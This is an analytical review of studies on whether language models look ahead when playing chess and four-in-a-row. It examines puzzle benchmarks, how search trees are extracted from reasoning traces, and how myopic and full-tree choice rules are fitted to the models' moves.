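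Changing the board can still change a leaf when the tree is hidden. Jenner and colleagues made paired positions for their experiments on the network's internals. They added or removed one pawn, or moved one other piece, and looked for changes after which the strong network gave the previous best move less than 10% probability while the small network's output hardly changed. The two boards look almost alike to a weak player, but the best move differs for a reason further down the tree. A player that only spots threats should play the same move on both boards, while one that searches should switch.

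Razlighi and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on chess puzzles, using the engine Stockfish to determine whether each change had made another move clearly best. They had trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on a million puzzles to give the move directly from a text description of the board. When the old move was still best, the model kept it 90.5% of the time. When the old move was no longer best, the model still chose it 65.6% of the time and found the new best move only 18.2% of the time. An image model trained on three times as many puzzles kept the outdated move 35.3% of the time and found the new one 39.5% of the time.

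Those figures measure how closely a player's choice follows the position, but not how far ahead the player looked, because the researchers did not require changes that a shallow evaluator would miss. Some of the changes put a piece under attack or open an immediate mate, which a material count or a mate-in-one check would catch. Combining the researchers' procedure with the weak-player filter would test search depth much better.

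Many providers let users set how much a model reasons, which plays the same role as a time limit in the human experiments. As with readable traces, better play at higher effort need not come from looking further ahead. In the study by Pleiss and colleagues, going from minimal to moderate effort cut GPT-5's average loss by 72%, but it also cut the number of illegal moves. For a hidden trace, it is better to give the model pairs of boards at several effort levels and check whether the switches appear in the order search would produce, with changes three plies deep coming before those at five.

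Even a perfect result would not show where the lookahead took place. The model might have written it out in the hidden trace or computed it while reading the board, or it might have learned in training to recognise the pattern.

### What current chess results say about depth

Playing strength is the most widely reported figure but the least useful one for this question. A rating combines legal play, opening knowledge, threat-spotting and search, so it can stay flat while search depth rises, as it did in the human time-limit experiment. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark of more than 50 models, rated OpenAI's o3 at low effort at only 758 Elo against chess engines. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported in April that Gemini 3.1 Pro led another chess leaderboard at 1,869. The two ratings are for different models against different sets of opponents, so they cannot be compared directly.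 The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena, a Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform that includes chess.

Puzzles come closer to positions where search and threat-spotting disagree. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 559 Lichess puzzles, with a list of the legal moves for each position. The table shows eight of the models and omits the ninth, which picks from the list without generating text.

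| Model | Tokens written per move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 944 | 55.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 8,227 | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% |

The three models that wrote at length scored highest, but Muse Spark wrote more than five times as much as Luna for the same score, and Flash Lite scored nearly as well as both with 14 tokens. Lesort and colleagues chose the models partly for their low cost, so these scores are little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The scores also come from different networks, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of longer thinking than scores from one network run at two settings would be.

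Solution length and difficulty rise together in this set. The puzzles of one or two moves all have difficulty ratings below 2,000, and those of three to five moves all have ratings above it. Lesort and colleagues warn against treating length and difficulty as independent. Splitting the scores by solution length and reading the drop as a limit on depth would therefore be misleading.

Scoring can also make accuracy fall steeply with puzzle length, even when depth makes no difference to the model. The model is asked for each move separately, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is correct. A model that finds 80% of moves at any depth would solve 80% of one-move puzzles, 51% of three-move puzzles and 33% of five-move puzzles. Scoring only the first move avoids this. It also tests the model when the whole line is still ahead, whereas the last move of a mating combination is only a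 mate in one.

Even the first move is an imperfect measure, because a check or capture can look attractive for shallow reasons and also start a long winning line. This is less of a problem with Epoch AI's puzzles, which are single moves with the most obvious captures removed. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, no frontier model reached 40%. Five human players rated between 1,700 and 2,400 each tried 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%. The puzzles are therefore hard, but they are not sorted by how many plies it takes to see the answer.

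*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (late 2026) had models predict a full principal variation, meaning their chosen move and the line they expected to follow it, for 1,000 tactical puzzles. One model, Queen, chose a first move free of mistakes in 91.6% of puzzles, but its whole line was free of mistakes in only 68.8%. For another, Gemini, the figures were 82.5% and 66.9%. So in about 23% of the puzzles for Queen, and 16% for Gemini, the model chose an acceptable move and then predicted a continuation that contained an error.

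The models may have picked those moves without using the continuation. But a player who follows the full-tree rule can also make an error late in a line and still choose well, if the error does not change which candidate ranks highest. A single predicted line cannot show which happened, because it leaves out the other candidates and the replies the model considered for them.

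## Turning a written trace into a search tree

A full reasoning trace usually includes the candidates that a model considered and dropped, so a careful reader can reconstruct the search tree from it. Chen and colleagues automated this for thousands of traces, which they collected by having language models play four-in-a-row against each other.

### The tournament

They entered 27 models in a round-robin tournament of 1,404 games. Each pair played four games and alternated who went first. At each turn, the model received the board and the colour to play, and answered with a row and a column, numbered from zero, so (2,4) means the third row and the fifth column.

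The board was written as a line of text, with letters for pieces, numbers for runs of empty squares and slashes between rows. A row written 1WBB5 has an empty square, a white piece, two black pieces and five more empty squares. (The paper's sample string has ten squares per row, one more than the board, presumably by mistake.) To find a diagonal that a person would see at once on a drawn board, a model has to count along several of these rows, and a miscount puts a piece in the wrong column.

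Fourteen entries returned full traces, including models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. GPT-OSS-120B counts twice, once at medium and once at high reasoning effort. Together they produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games, or nearly 700 per entry. Players averaged just under seven traces per game, and a full board would allow 18, so most games probably ended early.

### Finding the moves in the text

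Matching coordinates by their fixed form is a poor way to extract moves from a trace. A parser that does this finds 18.1 coordinates per trace, while human readers mark 6.3 moves. Even if the parser caught every real move, about two thirds of the coordinates it found would be something else.

Suppose a model writes that White has pieces on (1,1) and (1,2), that the model could block at (1,3), and that White might then switch to (2,2). Only two of these four coordinates are moves, the model's candidate at (1,3) and White's reply at (2,2). The other two describe the current board. Models also write coordinates when they follow a diagonal or list the squares a line still needs. A coordinate alone does not show whether it is a move, who would play it, or which earlier move it would follow.

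Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-5, which they call the *judge*, read each reasoning trace and its final answer and list every move explicitly considered in the text. They tuned the judge's instructions using a set of traces annotated by people, then ran it on the whole dataset.

The output is a nested list. The published example is

`[ [(2,4), [(1,3), (2,2)] ], [(0,3)] ]`

and stands for two candidate moves, (2,4) and (0,3). The model considered two replies to (2,4), at (1,3) and (2,2), and none to (0,3), which is a leaf. The judge's working format is slightly stricter, because each move opens a list of its own and the replies to it follow inside that list. The placement of one bracket then decides whether a move adds breadth or depth:

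- `["2,4", ["1,3"], ["2,2"] ]` has two alternative replies to (2,4).
- `["2,4", ["1,3", ["2,2"] ] ]` has one reply, at (1,3), and then a counter-reply by the model at (2,2).

In English the difference can come down to "or" against "then".

### What counts as considering a move

The judge's instructions settle many borderline cases, and some of these rules are debatable. Any square the model proposes for its own move counts as a candidate, even if the model rejects it in the same sentence. If the model mentions in passing that it could fill (2,1), (2,2) or (2,3), the judge records three candidates. Measured breadth therefore includes moves the model barely considered.

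The judge records squares that belong to an opposing threat as replies. If the model writes that White's vertical line in column 5 still needs rows 0, 1 and 3, the judge records three replies. The full-tree rule then treats each square as White's possible next move, even though the sentence may only describe a line that White could complete several turns later.

The two colours must alternate at every level, and the format has no empty entry for a skipped turn. Players often leave out the opponent's turn when they think ahead, as in "with this square and that one as well, I would have three in a row". The judge then has to drop the second piece or put it at the wrong depth.

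Repeated mentions of a move in the same place merge into one, so a candidate that the model examined five times looks the same in the tree as one it examined once. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for analyzing reasoning traces on mathematical problems, keeps this information. It stores a tree of partial solutions and the order in which the model visits the nodes, and labels each step as calculation, verification or backtracking. On one arithmetic puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini each followed a single path to the answer, and only Grok checked it afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same answer after trying several paths. For board games, a similar record would show whether a model went back to a candidate after finding a strong reply to it.

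The tree also leaves out the model's evaluations. If the model writes out a three-ply line and concludes that it loses, the tree records only the three squares. Researchers then have to score the final position themselves, using a heuristic function like the one fitted to human players. They are therefore testing whether the model acts on the values they assign to the leaves, which may differ from the values it wrote down.

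The judge reads the final answer as well as the reasoning, and its instructions count the chosen move as a candidate. The played move is therefore almost guaranteed to be in the tree, and Chen and colleagues later discarded any turn where it was missing. With four candidates in the tree, a random guess among them is right 25% of the time, against 5% for a guess among 20 legal moves. This accounts for some of the advantage of any tree-based rule over the no-tree rule. It doesn't affect the comparison between the myopic and full-tree rules, which choose from the same candidates.

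### How accurate the trees are

To compare the judge's trees with human ones, Chen and colleagues used a similarity score taken from ReJump:

similarity = 1 − (insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other) ÷ (number of nodes in the larger tree).

The score averaged 0.956, and 75.0% of the trees matched the human version exactly. Zeng and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro as their extractor, had reached 0.943 on a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers. On competition-style mathematics, where the boundaries between steps are less clear, human raters accepted only about 80% of their extractor's first attempts.

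Zeng and colleagues' version of the score compares only the shapes of the trees. They warn that two trees with the same structure can differ in content, and in a board game the content is the square. The published example, used here as the correct answer, has five nodes with the current position as the root. The table shows how four possible errors would affect the shape score and the two main choice rules.

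| Judge's error | Shape similarity | Myopic rule | Full-tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the reply (2,2) | 0.80 | No effect | Scores (2,4) by the other reply alone, perhaps too high |
| Takes (2,2) for a counter-reply to (1,3) | 0.60 | No effect | Scores a board with the wrong colour on (2,2) |
| Writes (2,3) instead of (2,2) | 1.00 | No effect | Scores the wrong board |
| Also lists (1,3) as a candidate | 0.83 | Has an extra move to choose from | Has an extra move to choose from |

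The exact-match rate is a better guide for this purpose, since a single wrong square spoils the match. By this measure, one tree in four contains an error, usually a small one. If exact matches score 1, the other trees must average about 0.82 for the overall score to be 0.956. In a tree of six moves, a score of 0.82 corresponds to a little more than one insertion or deletion. The scores would be somewhat too high for any trace that was also used to tune the instructions.

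The judge misses a larger share of moves deeper in the tree. Recall, the share of human-marked moves that the judge also found, falls from 0.973 at depth 1 to 0.837 at depth 4. The myopic rule uses only depth 1, so it works from a nearly complete list of moves. The full-tree rule takes its values from the leaves, and the judge misses about one in six moves at depth 4. If a tree has four moves at that depth and the misses are independent, the judge finds all four 49% of the time.

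Missed replies also tend to make a model that searches look myopic under the full-tree rule. As long as another reply remains, leaving one out can raise a candidate's value but cannot lower it. In the small tree, for example, A's value would rise without the reply that scores −3.0. Suppose a model writes out a strong reply to its favourite move and therefore plays something else. If the judge misses that reply, the full-tree rule predicts the favourite, and the model's choice counts as evidence that it ignored its own search. The effect is probably modest, because few trees reach depth 4 and recall is higher near the root, but a comparison of the two rules should account for it.

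One could measure the effect of the judge's errors directly by fitting the rules to the human-annotated traces twice, once with the human trees and once with the judge's. One could also delete moves from the judge's trees at random, at the measured error rates, and see how quickly the full-tree rule's fit worsens.

### Errors that a perfect extractor would copy

Human annotators can check whether the judge read the text correctly, but the text itself may describe an impossible board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, includes a tic-tac-toe trace with this problem. In the model's written plan, it takes the middle-right square and its opponent replies in the centre, which already holds an X. A faithful extractor would record one candidate move with one illegal reply.

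The model in this example chose an optimal move only because both available moves were optimal. It was playing O, judging by the piece count, and X threatened to complete a line on each of the two remaining squares. The model nevertheless wrote that its move forced a win. In another trace from the same study, the model miscounts the O pieces and the empty squares but still plays an optimal move.

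In four-in-a-row, researchers score each leaf on the true board. A model that misplaced one piece but then passed its values up the tree correctly would therefore look as if it had ignored them. Such errors, like the judge's omissions, count mainly against the full-tree rule.

Before fitting any rules, Chen and colleagues dropped turns with no valid move, no tree, or fewer than two candidates, since a single candidate offers no choice. They also dropped any model with fewer than 20 usable turns, which excluded Llama-3.3-70B and left 13 models. These filters are reasonable, but they bias the sample. If a model considers one forced move and follows it deeply, its tree has a single candidate, so that turn is left out of the analysis of choices.

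### The shape of the trees, and who won

The trees are small. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the 14 entries, with a mean of 1.78. An entry that averaged 1.00 practically never wrote out an opponent's reply. Every entry had more moves at depth 1 than at any other depth, so candidate moves averaged less than one written reply each.

Candidates without a written reply, like C in the small tree, are therefore common. An opponent's reply usually lowers a move's score, so the full-tree rule will often prefer a move because the model examined no reply to it. A thoughtful player would either look for a reply to C or allow for one it had not examined, but the full-tree rule makes no such allowance.

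Entries that wrote larger trees won more often, both across the whole field and within the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts win rate from the depth and breadth of the trees. Breadth had a coefficient of 0.075 (p = 0.0025) and depth one of −0.015 (p = 0.82). If those are in natural units, one more candidate per turn is associated with a win rate 7.5 percentage points higher, and one more ply with no gain. They conclude that entries that search more win more mainly because they consider more candidates.

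The result for breadth looks solid, but the p-value of 0.82 for depth is only weak evidence that depth has no effect. A high p-value can mean that an effect is close to zero or that there are too few data to measure it. With 14 entries and two predictors, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.12 for breadth and −0.16 to 0.13 for depth. The interval for depth includes negative values and the whole interval for breadth, so these data cannot rule out that an extra ply hurts, or that it helps as much as an extra candidate.

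Depth and breadth also rise together across the entries, which is part of why the depth estimate is so imprecise. Few entries searched deeply but narrowly, or broadly but shallowly, so the effects of depth and breadth are hard to separate. The 14 entries are not independent, since several come from the same family and two are the same network.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A losing player often faces an immediate threat, and the only sensible move is then to block it, so its trees will be narrow because it is losing. A player who is ahead has more freedom and may write down more options. Comparing only turns where neither side has an immediate threat would reduce this problem.

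Averaging over all turns hides differences in search depth in particular. Most positions in a normal game do not reward a long search, and a good player should not do one there. To play well, a model needs to look further when the position calls for it. Two models could have the same average depth even if one writes two plies everywhere and the other writes one ply in easy positions and six in hard ones. It would be better to measure depth only on diagnostic positions.

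Chen and colleagues describe the models' search as shallower than that of people, whose estimated depth in this game is 4 to 6 plies, but they advise caution about the comparison. The human estimate comes from a program that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to people's moves. The models' figure comes from their written traces, about six moves per trace, and leaves out anything the network computed without writing it down. Fitting the same program to the language models' moves, without using their traces, would give a number on the same scale.

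The named entries also date from 2024 and 2025, so the average of 1.78 plies applies to an older generation of models. Researchers could use the same method on newer models if their developers release full traces.

### Models that reason in moves

Extraction errors disappear if a model writes its reasoning only as moves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built such models for chess, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Each trace is a series of lines, and each line lists the two sides' alternating moves from the current position. Merging the lines that begin with the same moves produces the search tree without a judge.

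In one example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The trace has 15 lines that start with six candidate moves. Five of the lines begin with the same knight retreat, and four of those continue with different replies, so the five merge into one candidate with four replies. The longest line is seven plies. The model then plays the mate, which it could have chosen from the first ply alone.

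A tree read exactly from the trace can still contain illegal moves. In one of the 15 lines, White castles, Black moves a knight, and White then moves Black's other knight. The small chess models lose track of the board much as the models did in the tic-tac-toe traces, but here a program that knows the rules could find every such error.

The models trained in three stages. They first learned to predict moves in human games from the chess site Lichess. They then learned from artificial traces, which Shen and colleagues made by having a trained model with 200 million parameters propose eight first moves and play out several lines from each, averaging five plies per line. In this stage, the models also learned to end with the line that a chess engine judged best. Finally, they trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

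Shen and colleagues tracked the trees of two models, with 20 million and 50 million parameters, through this last stage. The trees grew wider, with more branches per node on average and more leaves relative to the maximum depth, which stayed roughly flat or dipped slightly. Stockfish ranked the candidates higher among all legal moves, and the replies the models expected from their opponents improved too, though less. The models also became more likely to include the right move in the trace and to play the best candidate they had written down.

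Shen and colleagues also checked whether each tree contained the start of the puzzle's solution. A tree passed at a given length if it had a path of that many plies on which the player's moves matched the solution; the opponent's replies did not have to match. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate at every length from one ply to four, but the gains shrank quickly with path length. After 1,000 training steps, few traces from the 50-million-parameter model contained the full four-ply path. They suggest that this kind of training improves how models propose and choose candidate moves faster than it improves long search.

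As in the tournament, better play came with more breadth and little change in depth. This evidence is cleaner in some ways, because it follows the same network as it improves and involves no extraction error. But the depth was partly the researchers' choice. The artificial traces taught the models to write lines of about five plies, and reinforcement learning then gave them little incentive to write longer ones, since 70% of its puzzles came from the two easiest of five difficulty bands. The models are also thousands of times smaller than the larger tournament entries. Harder puzzles, or artificial traces with longer lines, might have produced deeper trees.

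After the second stage, models that had learned to answer directly solved more puzzles on a single attempt than models that had learned to write a trace first. The traces helped only the larger models, and only when each puzzle allowed 16 attempts. To look for the cause, Shen and colleagues intervened as the models wrote their traces, replacing the opponent moves a model had predicted with those from the puzzle's solution and letting it continue from there. The models then solved more puzzles on the first attempt.

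In these models, the written replies affect the answer, but this does not establish minimax backup, because a correct reply also reveals part of the solution. If the opponent's reply is to capture on a certain square, the model can infer that the winning move probably put a piece there.

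## Fitting rival choice rules to the moves

A language model could choose a move from its written tree by minimax backup or by another method. Chen and colleagues expressed each method as a rule that gives every available move a probability. They then fitted the rules to the models' moves to find which one made those moves most probable.

### Four rules and one scoring formula

All four rules score positions with the heuristic function h(s) from the human study, without its random noise or pattern dropping. They differ in which moves they compare and in how they treat deeper positions. Let V(s) be the value a rule gives to position s, and let B(s) be the value backed up from the positions that follow s. B(s) is the highest V among those positions if it is the model's turn at s, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. For a leaf, which has no positions below it, V(s) = h(s) under every rule.

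| Rule | Moves it compares | Value of a position that is not a leaf | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-tree | Every legal move | V(s) = h(s) | Five weights and C |
| Myopic | The candidates in the tree | V(s) = h(s) | Five weights and C |
| Discount | The candidates in the tree | V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·B(s) | Five weights, C and γ |
| Full-tree | The candidates in the tree | V(s) = B(s) | Five weights and C |

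The no-tree and myopic rules apply the same formula to different lists of candidate moves, so comparing them shows how much the list helps. The myopic and full-tree rules use the same list, so comparing them shows whether the deeper positions help. The discount rule includes the myopic and full-tree rules as special cases, so once fitted, it cannot do worse than either on the same moves. The interesting result is therefore the fitted value of γ.

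### From values to probabilities

A rule that only named its favourite move would be hard to fit, because a single departure from it would have probability zero. Chen and colleagues therefore used a *softmax*, which turns the values into probabilities:

P(m) = exp(V(m)) / Σ exp(V(m′)),

where the sum runs over all the moves that the rule compares. Only differences between values matter. A move that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as probable, and a move that scores three points more is about 20 times as probable.

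In the small tree with candidates A, B and C, the myopic rule gives them values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2. The discount rule with γ at 0.5 gives −0.5, 0.75 and 0.2, and the full-tree rule gives −3.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows the resulting probabilities, and its last two columns give the negative log-likelihood, or misfit, if the model plays A or B.

| Rule | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Misfit if the model plays A | Misfit if it plays B |
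|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.652 | 0.240 | 0.108 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.537 | 0.310 | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| Full-tree | 0.017 | 0.565 | 0.418 | 4.07 | 0.57 |

Playing A is evidence for the myopic rule over the full-tree rule by 3.64, while playing B is evidence for the full-tree rule by only 0.86. This is because the full-tree rule gave A almost no chance, whereas the myopic rule gave B a reasonable one.

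If we treat turns as independent, which is only roughly true of moves from the same game, the probability of a series of moves is the product of the probabilities of the single moves. A gap of 0.01 in natural log-likelihood per move between two rules would be too small to notice on any one turn. Over 5,000 turns it adds up to 50, which makes the whole set of moves about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under the better rule. This ratio shows which rule is closer to the truth, but both could still describe the model's choices poorly.

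### Why there is no temperature

Softmax formulas often divide every value by a *temperature*, a number that sets how random the choices are. At a low temperature the best-scoring move is almost always chosen, and at a high one the choice is close to random. Chen and colleagues left the temperature out because it cannot be estimated separately from the weights. Doubling the temperature and all five weights together gives exactly the same probabilities, so the overall size of the weights already sets how random the choices are. Van Opheusden and colleagues had fixed the size of the noise in their program at 1 for the same reason, since doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the weights and the pruning threshold.

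The size of the fitted weights measures how consistently a model plays the moves that a rule prefers. If a rule describes the model badly, the fit shrinks the weights and the predictions move towards equal probabilities for all moves.

This can change which rule fits better. Suppose a model meets the position with A, B and C five times, and plays A once and B four times. With the values in the table, the total misfit is 6.14 for the myopic rule and 6.36 for the full-tree rule. The full-tree rule fits worse, even though it gives B the highest probability, because its probabilities are so extreme that the single A adds a lot to its misfit. Multiplying all its values by 0.275 lowers its total to 5.13. The best multiplier for the myopic rule, 0.245, lowers its total only to 5.41, so the full-tree rule now fits better. A fair comparison therefore has to give each rule its own best weights.

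### How the fitting works

Chen and colleagues fitted each rule separately to each language model's moves. They used L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based method that reduces the misfit while keeping each parameter within set limits. C had to lie between 0.25 and 5 and γ between 0 and 1, while the weights could take any value. Fitting these rules is much easier than fitting the human program, because the softmax gives the probability of a move directly, without simulation.

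A downhill method can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point, so the researchers started each fit from 20 random places. This matters more for the full-tree rule, because changing its weights can change which reply counts as the worst, and this can create several local minima. The misfit of the myopic rule has no such false minima when C is held fixed. If the method missed the best weights for the full-tree rule, the comparison would be biased towards the myopic rule.

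The softmax also explains two of the filters Chen and colleagues applied to the turns. If the move a model played is missing from its tree, every tree-based rule gives that move probability 0, and the misfit is infinite. If the tree has only one candidate, these rules all give it probability 1, so the turn can't be used to tell which of them is right. Of the 13 entries that remained after all the filters, Kimi-K2-Instruct had the fewest turns, 211.

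Chen and colleagues fitted all the observed moves together, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues held some moves out of the fit and predicted those. Overfitting is a small risk when six numbers are fitted to at least 211 moves, and it should affect the myopic and full-tree rules about equally.

The rules also lack a lapse rate, which in the human program allows for an occasional random move. Without one, a single move to which a rule gave a one-in-a-million chance adds 13.8 to the total, as much as 32 turns on which the model plays A under the myopic rule. A few odd moves could therefore decide a comparison of misfits, so it also helps to check how often each rule predicted the move correctly.

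### The myopic rule fits better

The myopic rule had a lower misfit than the full-tree rule for all 13 entries, and it also predicted their moves more accurately. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move played, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. These counts do not depend on how extreme the probabilities were. If the two rules had been equally good, each would have been right on about 874 of these turns, give or take about 21.

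A purely myopic player with some randomness would also produce turns like these 512, so they are not necessarily evidence that the models sometimes back up values. With the probabilities in the table, a myopic player chooses A 65% of the time and B 24% of the time. When it plays A or B, its move matches the myopic rule 73% of the time and the full-tree rule 27%. The observed split was 71 to 29. One invented position can't represent thousands of real ones, but it shows that a player that never backs up values could produce a split of this size. A player who followed the full-tree rule with the same amount of randomness would produce a split of 3 to 97.

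A model could also give the replies a small weight and still fit the myopic rule better than the full-tree rule. In the small tree, a player with γ at 0.2 values A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, so it prefers A, as a fully myopic player does. Comparing only the myopic and full-tree rules would miss this player's lookahead, which the discount rule is meant to detect. The fitted γ was close to zero for every entry.

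The discount rule would also tend to detect a model that searches only occasionally. If a player follows the full-tree rule on one turn in five and the myopic rule on the others, the best-fitting γ in the A/B/C position, with the scores held fixed, is about 0.1. A fitted γ near zero therefore suggests that a model searches rarely if ever, at least if the heuristic function describes how the models score positions.

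### Depth harm

Chen and colleagues summarize the comparison for each entry with a measure they call *depth harm*:

depth harm = misfit of the full-tree rule − misfit of the myopic rule.

A positive number means that using the deeper positions made the predictions worse. The number can be positive or negative on a single turn. In the small tree, for example, it is 3.64 if the model plays A and −0.86 if it plays B. Averaged over turns, it was positive for every entry and larger for entries that searched deeper.

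Depth harm is bound to have some link with tree depth, because the two rules are identical when a tree has no replies. It is zero for a model that writes no replies and can move away from zero only as the trees get deeper. Its sign is the informative part, because if the models had been backing up values, depth harm should have been negative, and more so for the entries with deeper trees.

The full-tree rule's bias towards candidates without a written reply could also explain the positive sign. In the small tree, the rule gives C a 42% chance, against 11% under the myopic rule, only because the tree contains no reply to C. If models write most of their replies under their favourite moves, the full-tree rule will keep predicting moves they barely considered. Depth harm would then grow with the number of replies even for a model that took those replies into account when choosing its move.

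One could test this by adding to the full-tree rule a fitted parameter that is subtracted from the value of any candidate with no written reply. If depth harm then fell to zero or below, the original rule would have failed because of how it treats those candidates. If depth harm stayed large, the case for myopia would be stronger.

### What the list of candidates adds

The tree-based rules fitted better than the no-tree rule, which Chen and colleagues take as confirmation that the written trees carry information about the choice of move. They measure the benefit of the list with a second quantity:

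candidate gain = misfit of the no-tree rule − misfit of the myopic rule.

For example, suppose that the position with A, B and C has 20 legal moves and that the 17 moves missing from the model's output all score 0. The no-tree rule spreads its probability over all 20 moves and gives A a probability of 0.261, for a misfit of 1.34. The myopic rule includes only A, B and C and has a misfit of 0.43. The candidate gain is 0.92.

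The gain would be 0.44 if the model had also listed seven of the other moves, and zero if it had listed all 20, since the two rules would then be the same. Across the entries, Chen and colleagues found that candidate gain fell steeply as search breadth rose. They conclude that for a model that considers only a few moves, the decisive step is choosing which moves to consider. For a model that considers many, they conclude that the list barely narrows the options, and predicting the move depends almost entirely on the heuristic scores.

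That interpretation is plausible, but part of the evidence for it follows from arithmetic. Removing moves from the list raises the probability of every move that stays, and the move played always stays because the researchers dropped turns where it was missing from the tree. So as long as the listed moves are legal, the myopic rule can never fit worse than the no-tree rule with the same weights, and giving it its own best weights can only improve the fit. Candidate gain therefore had to be zero or higher whatever the models wrote, and shorter lists left more room for a gain.

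Even a list of random squares would produce a gain if it included the move played. For example, on a list of A and two of the moves that score 0, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 0.787, and the candidate gain is 1.10. The model's real list has a smaller gain, 0.92, because B and C score closer to A.

A researcher could compare the real lists with random ones by replacing each list with one of the same length, made up of the move played and randomly chosen legal moves, and refitting the rule. Another way is to have the judge read only the part of the trace before the model settles on a move, which avoids using the move played at all. Without a check of this kind, the fall in candidate gain with breadth is weak evidence about how models choose.

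### Which fitted numbers go with winning

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the myopic rule's fitted parameters predict how often an entry wins. The overall size of the weights reflects consistency as well as preference, so they divided each weight by the weight for completed fours. None of the four remaining weights was significantly related to win rate, but the scaling factor C was, and entries with a higher C won more games.

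The meaning of a high C depends on whose patterns it multiplies. In Chen and colleagues' printed formula, it multiplies the patterns of "self". They describe a C above 1 as an offensive bias and conclude that the more successful models give more weight to their own threats. But in van Opheusden and colleagues' program, C multiplies the patterns of the player whose turn it is in the position being scored. The myopic rule only scores positions right after the model's own move, when it is the opponent's turn. Under that convention, C multiplies the opponent's patterns, so the result means that the more successful models give more weight to the opponent's threats.

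The defensive reading, in which C multiplies the opponent's patterns, explains the result better. In the earlier example, where a three is worth 4 points and C is 2, this reading led Black to block White's three. If C multiplies Black's own patterns instead, building a three scores 8 − 4 = 4 and blocking scores 0, so Black builds and White completes four on the next ply. On this second reading, models with a higher C would lose this way more often, and it is hard to see why they would win more games. Only the code for the fits can show which convention the researchers used.

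The convention for C also affects the full-tree rule. Two plies down, it is the model's turn again and it can win at once from a three of its own, whereas one ply down the opponent can still block that three. A C that follows the turn scores the winning three higher, but a C that always multiplies the model's own patterns scores both the same. If the fits used a C that always multiplies the model's own patterns, the full-tree rule had poorer leaf scores than the human program did, which would add to depth harm.

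The link between C and win rate is fairly weak evidence either way. It rests on 13 entries, several from the same families. The researchers also tested five fitted numbers, and even if none were related to win rate, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

The lack of a link for the other weights is weak evidence too, because the researchers divided them by the weight for fours. If a model always completes a four when it can, raising that weight always improves the fit, so the fitted value can become extremely large and make the other weights look tiny after the division. C is unaffected because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change it.

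### The contrast with people

Chen and colleagues call their result a striking reversal of the human one, in which a program predicted moves better with search than without it. In *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning*, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) compared their program with 22 alternatives across five experiments. The alternatives ranked in nearly the same order each time, with an average correlation of 0.93 between experiments. In the study where people practised over five sessions, the program was among the best in every session, including the first. Search also made beginners' moves easier to predict.

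The two studies ran slightly different tests. In the human study, the version without search compares every legal move, so it corresponds to the no-tree rule, not the myopic rule. The version with search builds its own tree, and fitting can adjust how far it searches and how much it prunes to match the person's moves. The full-tree rule has to use the tree that the judge extracted, even if that tree is missing replies or neglects candidates. This difference in flexibility could explain some of the reversal.

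A closer comparison with people would ignore the traces and fit the program that models human play to the language models' moves, with and without its search. If the version with search predicted the moves better, the language models would resemble people in their choices even though they made no use of the trees they wrote, and the search might be happening inside the network. If the version without search did as well or better, the contrast with people would no longer depend on how the judge read the traces.

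The two studies also differ in what goes with strong play. Among the people in the practice and time-limit experiments, playing strength had a correlation of 0.62 with estimated depth, −0.73 with the rate of overlooked patterns, and only 0.11 with the quality of the heuristic weights. Among the language models, depth did not predict win rate once breadth was taken into account, while breadth and C did. If C does measure the weight on the opponent's threats, the stronger players in both groups take more notice of threats on the board. A player can improve at this without looking past the next move.

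## Checking that the fit has not misread a searching model

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entries. The simplest explanation is that the models ignore the deeper plies they write. But the myopic rule could also fit better if a model used those plies in a way that the full-tree rule describes badly. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of this possibility, and most of the others could be tested just by refitting the data they already have.

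### Moves from simulated players

One way to check a fitting method is *model recovery*, in which researchers generate moves from one rule, fit all the rival rules to those moves, and see whether the rule that produced them fits best. Chen and colleagues did this, and the right rule fit best for 12 of the 13 entries. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest usable turns (211). The two rules give identical probabilities on any turn where no candidate has a written reply, so the number of turns that help to separate them may be much smaller than 211. The result for Kimi-K2-Instruct therefore means little by itself. For the other 12, a shortage of data is not a good explanation of why the myopic rule won.

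Recovery tests the fit only on simulated players. The simulated searcher follows the full-tree rule exactly. It scores leaves with the formula, considers only the written replies, and does not adjust the score of a candidate it has not examined. A real model could search well without doing any of these things, and the fit would still return one of the available rules as the best.

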